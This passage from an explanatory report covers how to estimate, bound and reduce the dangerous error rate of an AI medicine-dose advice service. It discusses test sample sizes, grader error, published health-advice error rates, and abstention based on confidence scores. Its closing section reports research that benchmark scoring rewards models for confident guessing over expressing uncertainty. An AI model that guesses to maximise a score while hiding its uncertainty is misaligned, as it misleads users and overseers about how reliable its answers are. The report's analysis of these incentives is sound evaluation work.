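The altered model has to make every important kind of failure more likely. Suppose it often recommends overdoses but almost never omits a warning, while the original sometimes does both. The test will probably produce no omitted warnings, so its estimate will be too low. If one turns up, its very large weight will make the estimate jump. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem "under-coverage" and warns that it can make the estimate collapse even when the altered model fails more often overall.

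Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, estimate how often a rare failure occurs without altering the model. Their program generates many answers in parallel and pauses periodically to judge, using signals from inside the model, which unfinished answers seem to be heading towards the failure. It then uses more of its computation to continue those. Each unfinished answer carries a share of the total probability, so the extra computation doesn't inflate the estimate. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than direct sampling on safety-related tasks, with both small and large models. Dorman and Gillman (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, similarly adapt methods from statistical physics and computational chemistry.

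These methods would help the operator of the dose service estimate how often the model makes a particular error, such as turning a weekly dose of methotrexate into a daily one. They would help less with the overall error budget, which depends on all the questions people ask, including those nobody thought to examine. Some also need access to the model's internal activity, which an operator that rents a model from another company may not have.

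### When failures come in groups

The 3/p rule assumes that each answer is independent of the others. But if a parent asks about five medicines in one conversation and the model misreads the child's weight at the start, all five doses could be wrong. So five correct answers in one conversation are weaker evidence than five correct answers given to different people.

Survey statisticians adjust for this with the *design effect*:

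1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of questions in each group and ρ is the correlation between failures within a group. With five questions per conversation and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8. The zero-failure test then needs about 108,000 questions instead of 60,000. The formula strictly describes the uncertainty in an estimated proportion, so it is only a rough guide for a test with no failures.

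Large groups can increase the required sample more than strong correlations do. If the test questions fall into groups of 600, each about one medicine and one reference text, a correlation of only 0.01 gives a design effect of about 7 and a required sample of about 420,000. The operator can reduce this number by covering more medicines with fewer questions on each, as long as the mix still reflects real use.

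If errors depend mostly on the question, asking 600 questions 100 times each gives little more evidence about the error rate than asking each question once. Counting the answers as 60,000 tests would then overstate the evidence. The repetition does show how much the model's answers vary from one attempt to the next.

Starting a new session for each test question removes one source of dependence, because the model can't carry a mistake over from an earlier exchange. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues did this in their main tests, but they also ran 299 reading questions in a single session. By the end, the model was receiving about 201 kilobytes of earlier conversation with each question. If real users hold long conversations, separate sessions leave out a condition that may affect the error rate, so the operator would do better to test whole conversations and treat the answers in each as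 a group.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) uses conservative Bayesian inference to allow for dependence between tests when an assessor can't rule it out. There is no standard value of ρ for AI answers, so the operator has to record which answers share a user, a medicine, a reference text or a software incident, and estimate the correlation from the failures in the test. If there are none, the operator has to use failures from other tests or assume a cautious value.

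### When the grader is wrong

The count of dangerous errors depends on the grader, whose accuracy has two parts. *Sensitivity* is the share of dangerous answers that the grader flags, and *specificity* is the share of sound answers that it passes. If the operator knows both, it can correct the result:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The correction works well when failures are common. Suppose a grader with 80 per cent sensitivity and 99 per cent specificity flags 8.9 per cent of answers. The true rate is (0.089 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.1, or 10 per cent.

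At the dose service's permitted rate, 60,000 answers contain three dangerous errors on average. The same grader would catch two or three of them and also raise about 600 false alarms. The number of false alarms would vary by chance by about 24 from test to test, far more than the number of real errors. If the false-alarm rate were 1.1 per cent instead of 1, the formula would give a dangerous-error rate of about 1 in 760. If the false-alarm rate were 0.9 per cent, the estimate would be negative.

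The operator therefore needs a second check rather than a correction. Pharmacists could review all 600 flagged answers in about 30 hours, at three minutes each, and discard the false alarms, but they wouldn't see the dangerous answers that the first grader missed. If the first grader catches only 80 per cent of dangerous answers, the rate of detected errors is 0.8p, and the zero-failure sample grows from 60,000 to 75,000. A design effect of 1.8 raises it further, to 135,000.

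The grader's 80 per cent sensitivity is also an estimate. If it came from a trial in which the grader caught 40 of 50 known dangerous answers, the true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 68 per cent, which would raise the required sample from 75,000 to about 88,000. The 50 examples also have to resemble the errors the service makes, because a grader that catches every tenfold overdose may still miss an omitted warning.

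The percentage of verdicts on which a model grader agrees with experts is of little use to the operator. If 1 answer in 20,000 is dangerous, a grader that passes every answer agrees with the experts 99.995 per cent of the time and catches none of the dangerous ones. The operator needs to know the grader's sensitivity to dangerous errors, measured separately for groups such as infants. Zhao treats two research questions as open: how many expert-checked cases each group requires, and whether a grader's measured error rates carry over from one language or group of users to another.

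Adding more model graders may not help, because two of them could agree when both make the same mistake about a medicine. Zhao points out that agreement between graders can't reveal a bias they share. Expert-checked cases can reveal it, but experts also disagree. In the Geneva study of discharge summaries, reviewers' agreement on which failures were present was only moderate to substantial.

### What a reliability claim has to name

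Zhao argues that it makes no sense to call a model reliable in general, because test results depend on the questions, the grader and the version of the service. A claim of reliability has to specify the users, what counts as one demand and as a failure, the version of the service, and the assessor's level of confidence.

His example, which uses invented figures, is a customer-support service that answers billing questions. The company will accept the service only if the upper bound on the probability of a serious failure, at 95 per cent confidence, is below 2.5 per cent per conversation. The test gives an estimate of 1.8 per cent and an upper bound of 2.9 per cent, so the company should not accept the service. The true rate may still be below 2.5 per cent, and a larger test might show this.

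A claim for the dose service might read: "For typed questions from members of the public in Great Britain, version 3.2 gives a dangerous answer to fewer than 1 in 20,000, at 95 per cent confidence." The operator would attach the definition of a dangerous error, the source of the question mix, the version of the grader and a review date.

For Zhao, the "version" includes the language model, the operator's instructions to it, the settings that control how it picks words, the reference texts, the filters, and the software that directs questions to one model or another. A change to any of these can alter the answers. Changes outside the service can also undermine the claim. If a newspaper recommends the service to new parents, the mix of questions shifts. A new grader can change the measured error rate even when the answers stay the same.

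The old result doesn't automatically apply to a replacement model, because those 60,000 clean answers came from a different system. Zhao cites a study by Chen and colleagues that found substantial differences in behaviour between versions of ChatGPT only months apart. A newer model may well be better on average and still make a new and dangerous mistake about one medicine.

Under this rule, if the operator changed models four times a year and repeated the basic test each time, pharmacists would need 12,000 hours to check the answers. Littlewood and Strigini explain that conventional engineers don't start from nothing after every small change, because they build trust through a series of small improvements to proven designs. For software, however, Littlewood and Strigini note that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two programs are. The problem is worse for language models, whose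 accuracy can shift when only the format of a prompt changes.

An operator could use the old result, discounted for the differences between the two versions, as part of a Bayesian prior for the new one. If the operator had good reason to be 90 per cent sure that the new error rate was no higher than 1 in 200,000, the conservative calculation above would cut the new test to about 17,000 clean answers. The old test alone can't justify that belief, because 60,000 clean answers support a bound of only 1 in 20,000, even for the version tested. Zhao suggests lighter monitoring between full tests, with a full test after any material change, but acknowledges that nobody has yet validated his framework as a whole.

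## Measured error rates of AI systems and of people

Measured rates of bad health advice from AI systems range from no harmful answers to 86 per cent of urgent cases missed. The studies used different systems, questions, definitions of an error and denominators. Few of these rates can be compared with each other, and none can be compared directly with a limit of 1 dangerous error in 20,000 questions.

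### Health questions written to be difficult

In February 2025, Tiller and colleagues put 50 questions to each of five publicly available chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek), with ten questions each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts in each field rated the answers. *BMJ Open* published the audit in April 2026. HealthDay's *Chatbots Do Not Perform Well for Misinformation-Prone Health Topics* (2026) reports that 49.6 per cent of the 250 answers were problematic, 30 per cent "somewhat" and 19.6 per cent "highly".

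An answer was problematic if it could plausibly lead a lay person to an ineffective treatment, or to harm, when followed without professional guidance. This definition covers more than dangerous errors, because many ineffective treatments injure nobody. The questions were also harder than usual. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* explains that the researchers wrote them to push the models towards misinformation or inadvisable treatments, and accept that this may have overstated the problem. Of the 49 highly problematic answers, 40 came from open-ended prompts, which typically asked for a list. Closed questions, which often had one correct answer, produced far fewer.

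This makes the audit a debug test, in Zhao's terms. It is good evidence that chatbots of early 2025 would repeat popular health myths when a question prompted them to, and that they seldom refused to answer (2 of 250 questions). It doesn't show how often people who ask ordinary questions get bad advice, and the chatbots have changed since.

The definition of an error can affect the measured error rate as much as the choice of questions. Draelos and colleagues tested four chatbots, including GPT-4o, on patients' requests for medical advice. According to *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, between 21.6 per cent (Claude) and 43.2 per cent (Llama) of the answers were problematic, but only 5 to 13 per cent were unsafe. Llama's error rate is therefore about 43 per cent if all problematic answers count as errors, but 13 per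 cent if only unsafe ones do.

Some recent results look much better. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* covers 44 answers about a wrist injury, 11 each from ChatGPT 5.5, Perplexity, Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Eight answers, all from Copilot or Gemini, contained an inaccurate or misleading statement, and none of the 44 met the study's criterion for potentially harmful advice. But the sample is very small. Even if the answers were independent, the true rate of potentially harmful answers could be as high as 1 in 15, at 95 per cent confidence.

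Chatbots can give potentially harmful answers even on topics that seem safe. In *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses*, five chatbots answered 58 questions about vegetarian and vegan diets, and all five produced some potentially harmful content.

### Errors per sentence

Some studies count errors by the sentence, which produces much smaller numbers. Asgari and colleagues tested their error-grading scheme, CREOLA, on clinical notes that a language model had written from consultations. Clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences and found that 1.47 per cent contained a hallucination, meaning a statement that the consultation did not support. The omission rate was 3.45 per cent of the sentences in the consultation transcripts, which were used as the denominator because omitted statements do not appear in the notes.

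A doctor who signs a note is responsible for all of it, so the rate per note is more useful than the rate per sentence. If 1.47 per cent of sentences contain a hallucination and these fall at random, about 36 per cent of 30-sentence notes will contain at least one. The share is lower if hallucinations cluster in a few notes. Both figures mix trivial errors with serious ones. The study used GPT-4, a 2023 model, so it is now mainly useful as an example of method.

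### Severe errors in advice to doctors

A test that counts only severe errors is closer to what the operator of the dose service needs. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built one from 100 electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor asks a specialist for advice about a patient. They altered details to protect patients' identities. Specialists also approved ten variants of each case, with changes that should not affect the advice.

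For each case, three physicians rated about 42 possible actions, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug. A system commits an error of commission if it recommends an inappropriate action, and an error of omission if it leaves out an appropriate one. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians gave it the most extreme rating.

In the mid-2026 version of the study, Wu and colleagues report on 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. The systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases, and the clinical tools had the lowest rates. More than 80 per cent of the severe errors were omissions. Every model did worse on the variants, although the right advice had not changed.

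Wu and colleagues also calculated that a doctor who received no advice and did nothing could cause severe harm in 37 per cent of cases, a higher rate than for any of the models. In the other 63 per cent, there was no action that all three physicians considered severely harmful to omit. If all the best system's severe errors were omissions, it made them in 2.9 per cent of all cases but in about 8 per cent of the cases where an omission could be severe.

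Language models also graded the answers. They agreed with physicians about as closely as physicians agreed with one another, but they were strict, often scoring an action as missing when an answer implied it without stating it. A doctor might well have inferred the action, but a parent reading an answer about a dose might not. Wu and colleagues warn that their rates describe the selected cases and are not rates of harm in real care.

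### Failing to recognise an emergency

*CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models on triage, which here means advising members of the public how soon to seek help. Its 123 test cases unfold in stages as the patient reveals more, giving 269 points at which a model has to respond. At 51 of those points, the right advice was to seek urgent care, which includes same-day care.

Each model answered twice, once with only the patient's words and once with a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. The table gives the share of urgent cases in which the model failed to advise urgent care, and the share of the other 218 cases in which it advised urgent care unnecessarily.

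| Model | Urgent cases missed, no instruction | Urgent cases missed, with instruction | False alarms, no instruction | False alarms, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15.7% | 9.8% | 18.3% | 16.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.6% | 13.7% | 10.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 5.9% | 11.8% | 26.6% | 14.7% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 5.9% | 19.6% | 20.2% | 6.4% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 | 86.3% | 56.9% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

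HuatuoGPT-o1 is an openly available model built for healthcare, so its results show that medical training alone doesn't guarantee safe triage. Without the instruction, the two smaller models from OpenAI and Google missed the fewest emergencies but raised the most false alarms. The instruction reduced their false alarms but made them miss more emergencies. An operator who tested only for missed emergencies, or only for false alarms, could choose the wrong model or instruction.

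The differences between the better models are uncertain because they rest on few cases. GPT-5.5's improvement from 15.7 to 9.8 per cent is a fall from eight missed cases to five, out of 51. Even if the cases were independent, five misses would be compatible with a true miss rate from about 3 to 21 per cent.

There are also reasons to doubt the scoring. GPT-5.5 helped to construct the cases and graded the answers, including its own. A doctoral candidate in public health screened the cases it had flagged, and a medical trainee reviewed those that needed clinical judgment. Two people checked 120 of the model's grades. On whether the advice was urgent, one agreed with the model in 99.2 per cent of cases and the other in 95.0 per cent. A disagreement of 5 per cent is about half the size of the 9.8 per cent miss rate. Hua and colleagues also capped the length of answers. The cap may have affected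 14 per cent of those written without the instruction, some of which might otherwise have gone on to recommend urgent care.

A February 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* found a much higher miss rate in ChatGPT Health, a product for the public. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* describes the study as the first independent safety evaluation of the product since its launch that January. According to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, Ramaswamy and colleagues used 60 clinician-written patient stories, each under 16 different conditions, and three physicians independently assigned the right level of urgency. ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 52 per cent of true emergencies and too much in 65 per cent of non-urgent cases. It did well on the two levels in between.

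These results don't show that ChatGPT Health is over three times as dangerous as GPT-5.5. The physicians in the *Nature Medicine* study separated emergencies from urgent cases, so advice to see a doctor the same day would presumably have failed as a response to an emergency, whereas it would have passed in CARE-Bench. The 960 answers also came from only 60 stories, so they provide much less independent evidence than 960 separate cases would.

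### What newer models change

The 11 models in CARE-Bench did not include GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, after Wu and colleagues had run their tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the company's own results on HealthBench, a family of health tests that award an answer points for meeting listed criteria. The scores below include a penalty for long answers, which otherwise have more chances to earn points.

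| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional (questions from clinicians) | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |

Astra has clearly improved on questions from clinicians, but its score on the original HealthBench is less than two points above GPT-5.5's. OpenAI believes the original test is close to the point where noise hides further progress. It recommends the Professional version, which better predicts improvement on OpenAI's other internal tests.

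None of these scores is an error rate. An answer can lose points for leaving out something useful, so a score of 64.7 doesn't mean that 35.3 per cent of answers were wrong. A system that scores 95.5 might still give a few lethal answers. OpenAI had to revise Astra's scores 19 days after publication because it had misconfigured the test, a mistake that outsiders would have found hard to detect.

OpenAI measures factual errors on past conversations in which users had reported one. Astra made substantially fewer errors on these conversations than GPT-5.6 Sol, so the older error rates in medicine are probably too high for the newest models. Nobody can calculate the current rates from these results, however, because OpenAI selected conversations with reported errors and expects the error rates on them to be much higher than in normal use.

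### Invented references and court cases

Models also invent sources, and this error rate is usually measured as a share of the references given. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, the share of references that did not exist ranged from 18.2 to 50.0 per cent for ChatGPT-5.2 and from 10.0 to 58.3 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70 per cent of the questions, which limits how many it can invent but leaves readers no sources to check for those answers.

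A rate per reference understates how often readers encounter invented references. If each answer cites five references, and each reference independently has a 20 per cent chance of being invented, about 67 per cent of answers will contain at least one invented reference.

Invented sources are best known from the law, where judges have caught lawyers citing cases that a chatbot made up. A list of these incidents shows that the problem is real, but it can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers have drafted with AI. A thousand known incidents would be a rate of 1 in 1,000 if lawyers had drafted a million filings this way, but 1 in 100,000 if they had drafted 100 million. The list also leaves out incidents that nobody noticed. A rising count could mean that the models are getting worse, that more lawyers use them, or that more judges check the citations.

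The list is also biased towards errors that are easy to prove. An opposing lawyer can look up a case and find that it doesn't exist. If a chatbot tells a tenant the wrong deadline for an appeal, the tenant may miss it, and the court may never learn why. Collections of mistaken AI news summaries have the same weakness. To measure an error rate, researchers have to ask a system a known number of questions and check every answer, including the ones that look right.

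### People on the same questions

An AI error rate is easier to judge alongside a human error rate for the same questions, scored the same way. *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery* makes this comparison for questions about weight-loss surgery. Of about 640 expert answers, 17.3 per cent were incorrect and 9.8 per cent were potentially harmful or misleading, compared with 5.4 per cent and 2.7 per cent of about 600 chatbot answers. None of the answers from ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, both now very old models, were rated incorrect, but 12.5 per cent of Llama's were.

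Experts in this surgery are unlikely to mislead 1 patient in 10. The scale treats an answer that omits key information as incorrect, which may favour a chatbot that writes four paragraphs over a busy expert who types two sentences. In a clinic, the expert could also ask questions and notice that the patient had misunderstood. The comparison is fair for typed answers, but it probably underestimates the quality of the experts' usual work.

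The Danish validation of a diagnostic algorithm that Lenskjold and colleagues described also held the algorithm and human readers to the same standard, and the algorithm was wrong about as often as the readers. Broader comparisons increasingly favour AI. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) concludes from recent trials and evaluations that the best models can match or outperform clinicians on selected tasks in diagnosis and treatment planning. It adds that most of the studies used simulated cases, so they don't establish that the models are safe with real patients.

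Human error rates from a different task are a poor substitute for rates measured on the same task. The Swedish survey by Arvidsson and colleagues described a hypothetical nurse who failed to refer 16 of every 100 true emergencies. That is close to GPT-5.5's 15.7 per cent, but the figure comes from a questionnaire scenario in which all the patients had chest pain, and referring a patient is not the same as advising one at home. The American Heart Association's 95 per cent figure for emergency call-takers is a goal, not a measured rate.

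A pharmacy's dispensing error rate would also be a poor baseline for the dose service. It measures errors per item dispensed rather than per question answered, and a pharmacist who puts the wrong box in a bag may still give excellent advice. A useful baseline would be pharmacists' error rate on a sample of the questions users ask the service, with the same grader scoring both sets of answers without knowing who wrote them.

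### What happens when people use the model

A model's accuracy on its own can differ a lot from the accuracy of the people it helps. Wu and colleagues examined this in a randomised study of 101 US generalist physicians. Each wrote treatment plans for six of the consultation cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. The grader scored each plan on the share of its recommendations that were appropriate and the share of appropriate actions that it included, with more weight for severe errors.

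Physicians scored higher when they had access to AI, but still lower than many AI systems working alone. Some never used the model, GPT-5.4, and those who did sent it only 1.8 messages per case on average. Transcripts show that GPT-5.4 often suggested appropriate actions that the physician left out of the plan. Physicians also thought of things that GPT-5.4 missed. If they had added all of its suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' or the model's.

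Unlike these doctors, members of the public have no medical training and no complete written case to work from. Someone who is frightened or in pain may leave out an important detail, which the model then has to ask for. In CARE-Bench, when the right response was to ask for more information, the models did so only 19.0 per cent of the time without the instruction and 33.5 per cent with it. Their most common mistake was to advise a non-urgent visit to a professional without asking first, which they did 35 per cent of the time without the instruction and 42 per cent with it.

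On the public half of the test, with the instruction, the models gave the right type of advice 73.9 per cent of the time once the patient had revealed everything, but only 58.4 per cent of the time over all stages. The final stages contain a different mix of urgent and non-urgent cases, which may explain some of the gap. The models got every stage right in only 34.9 per cent of cases. Hua and colleagues also point out that their simulated patients are cooperative and that real ones may answer indirectly or misunderstand the advice.

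For the dose service, the equivalent mistake is giving a dose for a child without asking the child's weight. A test that always supplies the weight would miss this mistake. The operator would learn more from a trial in which parents type their own questions and then say what dose they would give, because it would show both when the model fails to ask and when parents misread the answer.

### Which rates can be compared

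| Error | Who or what answered | Rate | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problematic answer | Five chatbots, February 2025 | 49.6% | 250 answers to questions written to strain the models |
| Highly problematic answer | The same five chatbots | 19.6% | The same 250 answers |
| Inaccurate or misleading statement | Four chatbots, including ChatGPT 5.5 | 18.2% | 44 answers about a wrist injury |
| Hallucination | GPT-4 | 1.47% | 12,999 sentences in clinical notes |
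| Potentially severe error | 24 AI systems, mid-2026 | 2.9–24.6% | Consultation cases |
| Potentially severe error | Nobody (doing nothing) | 37% | Consultation cases |
| Urgent case missed | GPT-5.5, no instruction | 15.7% | 51 urgent cases |
| Urgent case missed | GPT-5.5, short instruction | 9.8% | The same 51 urgent cases |
| Emergency under-triaged | ChatGPT Health, early 2026 | 52% | Answers to emergency cases |
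| Invented reference | ChatGPT-5.2 | 18.2–50.0% | References given |
| Potentially harmful or misleading answer | Experts in weight-loss surgery | 9.8% | About 640 answers |
| Potentially harmful or misleading answer | Chatbots, including ChatGPT-4 | 2.7% | About 600 answers |

Error rates can be compared when the questions and the definition of an error are the same. This is true of the experts in weight-loss surgery and the chatbots, of GPT-5.5 with and without the instruction, and of the 24 AI systems and doing nothing. Differences between the other rates mostly reflect how the researchers designed their studies. For example, GPT-4's 1.47 per cent looks far better than GPT-5.5's 9.8 per cent only because the first is a percentage of sentences and the second is a percentage of emergencies.

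None of these rates can be compared directly with the budget of 1 dangerous error in 20,000 questions. The rates of potentially severe errors are the closest match, and even the lowest, 2.9 per cent, is 580 times the permitted rate. But those cases were difficult enough for a doctor to consult a specialist, and the strict grading of omissions raised the rate further. Questions about the dose of a common medicine should be much easier.

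An operator can convert the error rate for one kind of question into expected errors a year if it knows how common such questions are. Suppose 1 in 1,000 questions to the dose service comes from someone who needs urgent care, such as a parent whose child has swallowed a bottle of tablets. If the model missed 9.8 per cent of these, it would make 98 dangerous errors a year, about twice its whole budget. Such questions would have to be rarer than about 1 in 2,000 for the model to stay within the budget, even if it made no other dangerous errors.

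## Withholding answers when confidence is low

A service can make fewer dangerous errors without a better model if it withholds the answers most likely to be wrong, a practice known as *abstention*. A satellite navigation receiver does much the same when it stops giving guidance because its error bound has grown too large. For the hypothetical dose service, the procedure would be:

1. The model drafts an answer.
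2. The software gives the draft a confidence score.
3. The software compares the score with a threshold that the operator has set in advance.
4. If the score reaches the threshold, the user sees the answer. Otherwise the service refers the question to a pharmacist.

*Coverage* is the share of questions that the service answers itself. Suppose 1 draft in 100 is dangerously wrong, and the filter withholds 90 per cent of those drafts and 20 per cent of the rest. A year's questions then divide as follows.

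| | Drafts | Withheld | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Other | 990,000 | 198,000 | 792,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 207,000 | 793,000 |

With the filter, the service answers about 79 per cent of questions. Dangerous errors fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 questions asked, which is still 20 times the budget of 50 a year. On the injury figures assumed earlier, the filter would prevent about 180 serious injuries a year if the service referred the remaining questions, but would cause about 20 if it refused them.

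To meet the budget, the filter would have to withhold 99.5 per cent of the dangerous drafts. Raising the threshold would catch more of them, but it would also withhold more sound answers. The next table assumes that the scores of dangerous drafts and of other drafts form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, spaced so that one threshold gives the 90 and 20 per cent figures above.

| Dangerous drafts withheld | Other drafts withheld | Coverage | Dangerous errors a year |
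|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 98% | 5,000 |
| 90% | 20% | 79% | 1,000 |
| 99% | 58% | 42% | 100 |
| 99.5% | 67% | 32% | 50 |

At the last threshold, the service meets its error budget but turns away about two-thirds of its users. If the operator kept the original threshold, the model would have to improve until only 1 draft in 2,000 was dangerous.

### What a confidence score has to do

A confidence score is *calibrated* if it matches how often the answers are right. For example, about 80 per cent of answers with a score of 80 per cent should be correct. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares calibration to weather forecasting. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance of rain, it rains about 30 per cent of the time.

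A calibrated score can still be useless for deciding which answers to withhold. If 1 per cent of answers are wrong and every answer gets a score of 99 per cent, the score is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate the wrong answers from the right ones. The score also needs *discrimination*, the tendency for wrong answers to score lower than right ones. An operator can use a badly calibrated score if it has good discrimination, because testing will show the error rate at each threshold.

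Calibration does matter if the operator works out the threshold from the costs of each outcome. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a withheld answer earns nothing and an error costs L points. An answer with a probability c of being right is worth c − (1 − c)L points on average, which is above zero only if

c > L ÷ (1 + L).

A penalty of 3 gives a threshold of 75 per cent, and a penalty of 9 gives 90 per cent. Under the earlier assumptions about injuries, one dangerous error does as much harm as 200 needless refusals, so the dose service should withhold an answer unless the answer is at least 99.5 per cent certain not to be dangerous. Few scores are likely to be accurate enough to distinguish a risk of 1 in 100 from 1 in 200.

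Even with a perfect confidence score, this threshold would not guarantee that the service met its budget. If every answer had exactly a 1 in 200 chance of being dangerous, the service would make 100 times as many dangerous errors as its budget allows.

### Where the score comes from

The simplest approach is to ask the model to state its confidence, or to let it decline to answer. Okutomi (2026), in *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, tested both on GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, using 532 yes-or-no factual questions. When the model had to answer, it was right on 63.9 per cent of the questions and wrong with a stated confidence of at least 80 per cent on 21.1 per cent. When it could decline, it answered only 42.7 per cent of the questions. Confident errors fell to 2.8 per cent of all questions, but correct answers fell by half, to 31.8 per cent. Newer models may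 do better, and Okutomi warns that the question set, which nobody else validated, may contain mistakes.

The software can also use *token probabilities*, the model's estimates of how likely each word or piece of a word is to come next. Combining these gives the probability of the answer's wording, not the probability that its claim is true. A correct dose can get a low probability because there are many ways to phrase it. Kalai and colleagues explain that the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, tends to produce calibrated probabilities. Later training can undo this. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), fine-tuning often makes the probabilities more extreme, and training on human ratings can reward confident answers whether or not they are right.

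A third option is to ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* explains that a model that lacks the knowledge to answer may produce incompatible answers. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple version of this method on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 difficult factual questions. Each model answered twice, judged whether its answers were consistent, and abstained if they were not. The reported scores imply the following results.

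| Model | Correct, without check | Correct, with check | Wrong, without check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models, and a third from Claude. That is useful, but well short of the 90 per cent in the worked example. The check also can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

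Finally, developers can train a separate program, a *detector*, to predict which answers are wrong. It learns from graded examples and may also use the model's internal activity. Research cited in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that this activity contains information about whether an answer is true. Finding enough examples of errors is difficult. If 1 draft in 100 is dangerous, pharmacists would have to grade about 100,000 drafts to collect 1,000 dangerous ones. The detector may still miss kinds of error that were absent from its examples, and the operator would have to retest it whenever the model changes.

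### Confidence in dangerous answers

All these methods depend on the model being less confident when it is wrong. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this holds for dangerous mistakes. Its benchmark, RadSaFE-200, has 200 multiple-choice radiology questions in text form. A radiologist marked which wrong options could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement if someone acted on them, and choosing one of these counted as a *high-risk error*.

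Wind and colleagues tested 34 models under six conditions, which differed in the information that came with the question. They measured confidence by repeating each question and checking how consistently the model answered. A confidence of 100 per cent means it chose the same option every time. The table shows averages over all the models for five of the conditions.

| Information given to the model | High-risk errors | Confidence when correct | Confidence on high-risk errors |
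|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0% | 94.9% | 87.8% |
| A clinician's explanation | 2.6% | 98.5% | 85.4% |
| The same explanation with a distracting sentence | 3.5% | 98.3% | 88.3% |
| A report from a multi-step search | 10.3% | 96.8% | 93.0% |
| As much retrieved text as would fit | 10.6% | 91.6% | 81.4% |

The clinicians' explanations greatly reduced high-risk errors, but models remained confident in the remaining errors. Wind and colleagues treat that condition as an upper limit on what good information can achieve, because the clinicians knew the right answers when they wrote the explanations. The multi-step search made models more accurate than they were without any information, but also more confident in their high-risk errors.

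Average confidence does not show how well a threshold would work, because that depends on how much the scores overlap. The rate of high-confidence errors is a more direct measure. Without extra information, models made high-risk errors on 12.0 per cent of questions, and on 8.0 per cent they did so with a confidence of at least 80 per cent. A threshold of 80 per cent would therefore have let two-thirds of the high-risk errors through.

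Taking a majority vote among a model's repeated answers didn't help much either. In eight models without extra information, it reduced high-risk errors from 9.4 to 9.1 per cent. On each of the 15 worst questions, between 18 and 33 of the 34 models made a high-risk error. Repeating a question gives little protection against an error that the model makes consistently.

Okutomi found a similar result in three small open models. Slightly disturbing their internal representation of a question had about the same effect whether GPT-4.1 mini had confidently answered that question correctly or incorrectly. This suggests that confident errors need not be fragile, but the test is indirect because the three models may have made their own errors on other questions.

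RadSaFE-200 is limited as evidence about the dose service because its questions offer four or five options, whereas a dose answer is free text, and because the 34 models tested include some very small ones. But better models may not solve the problem, since the more accurate models in the test tended to be more confident when they were wrong.

### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that the way developers score models encourages this overconfidence. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing, so guessing is the better strategy however unsure the model is. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found only one that gave any credit for expressing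 uncertainty, and it gave very little.

On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6 per cent of questions correctly and 76.8 per cent incorrectly. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0 per cent correctly and 20.8 per cent incorrectly, and declined the rest. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made more than three times as many errors.

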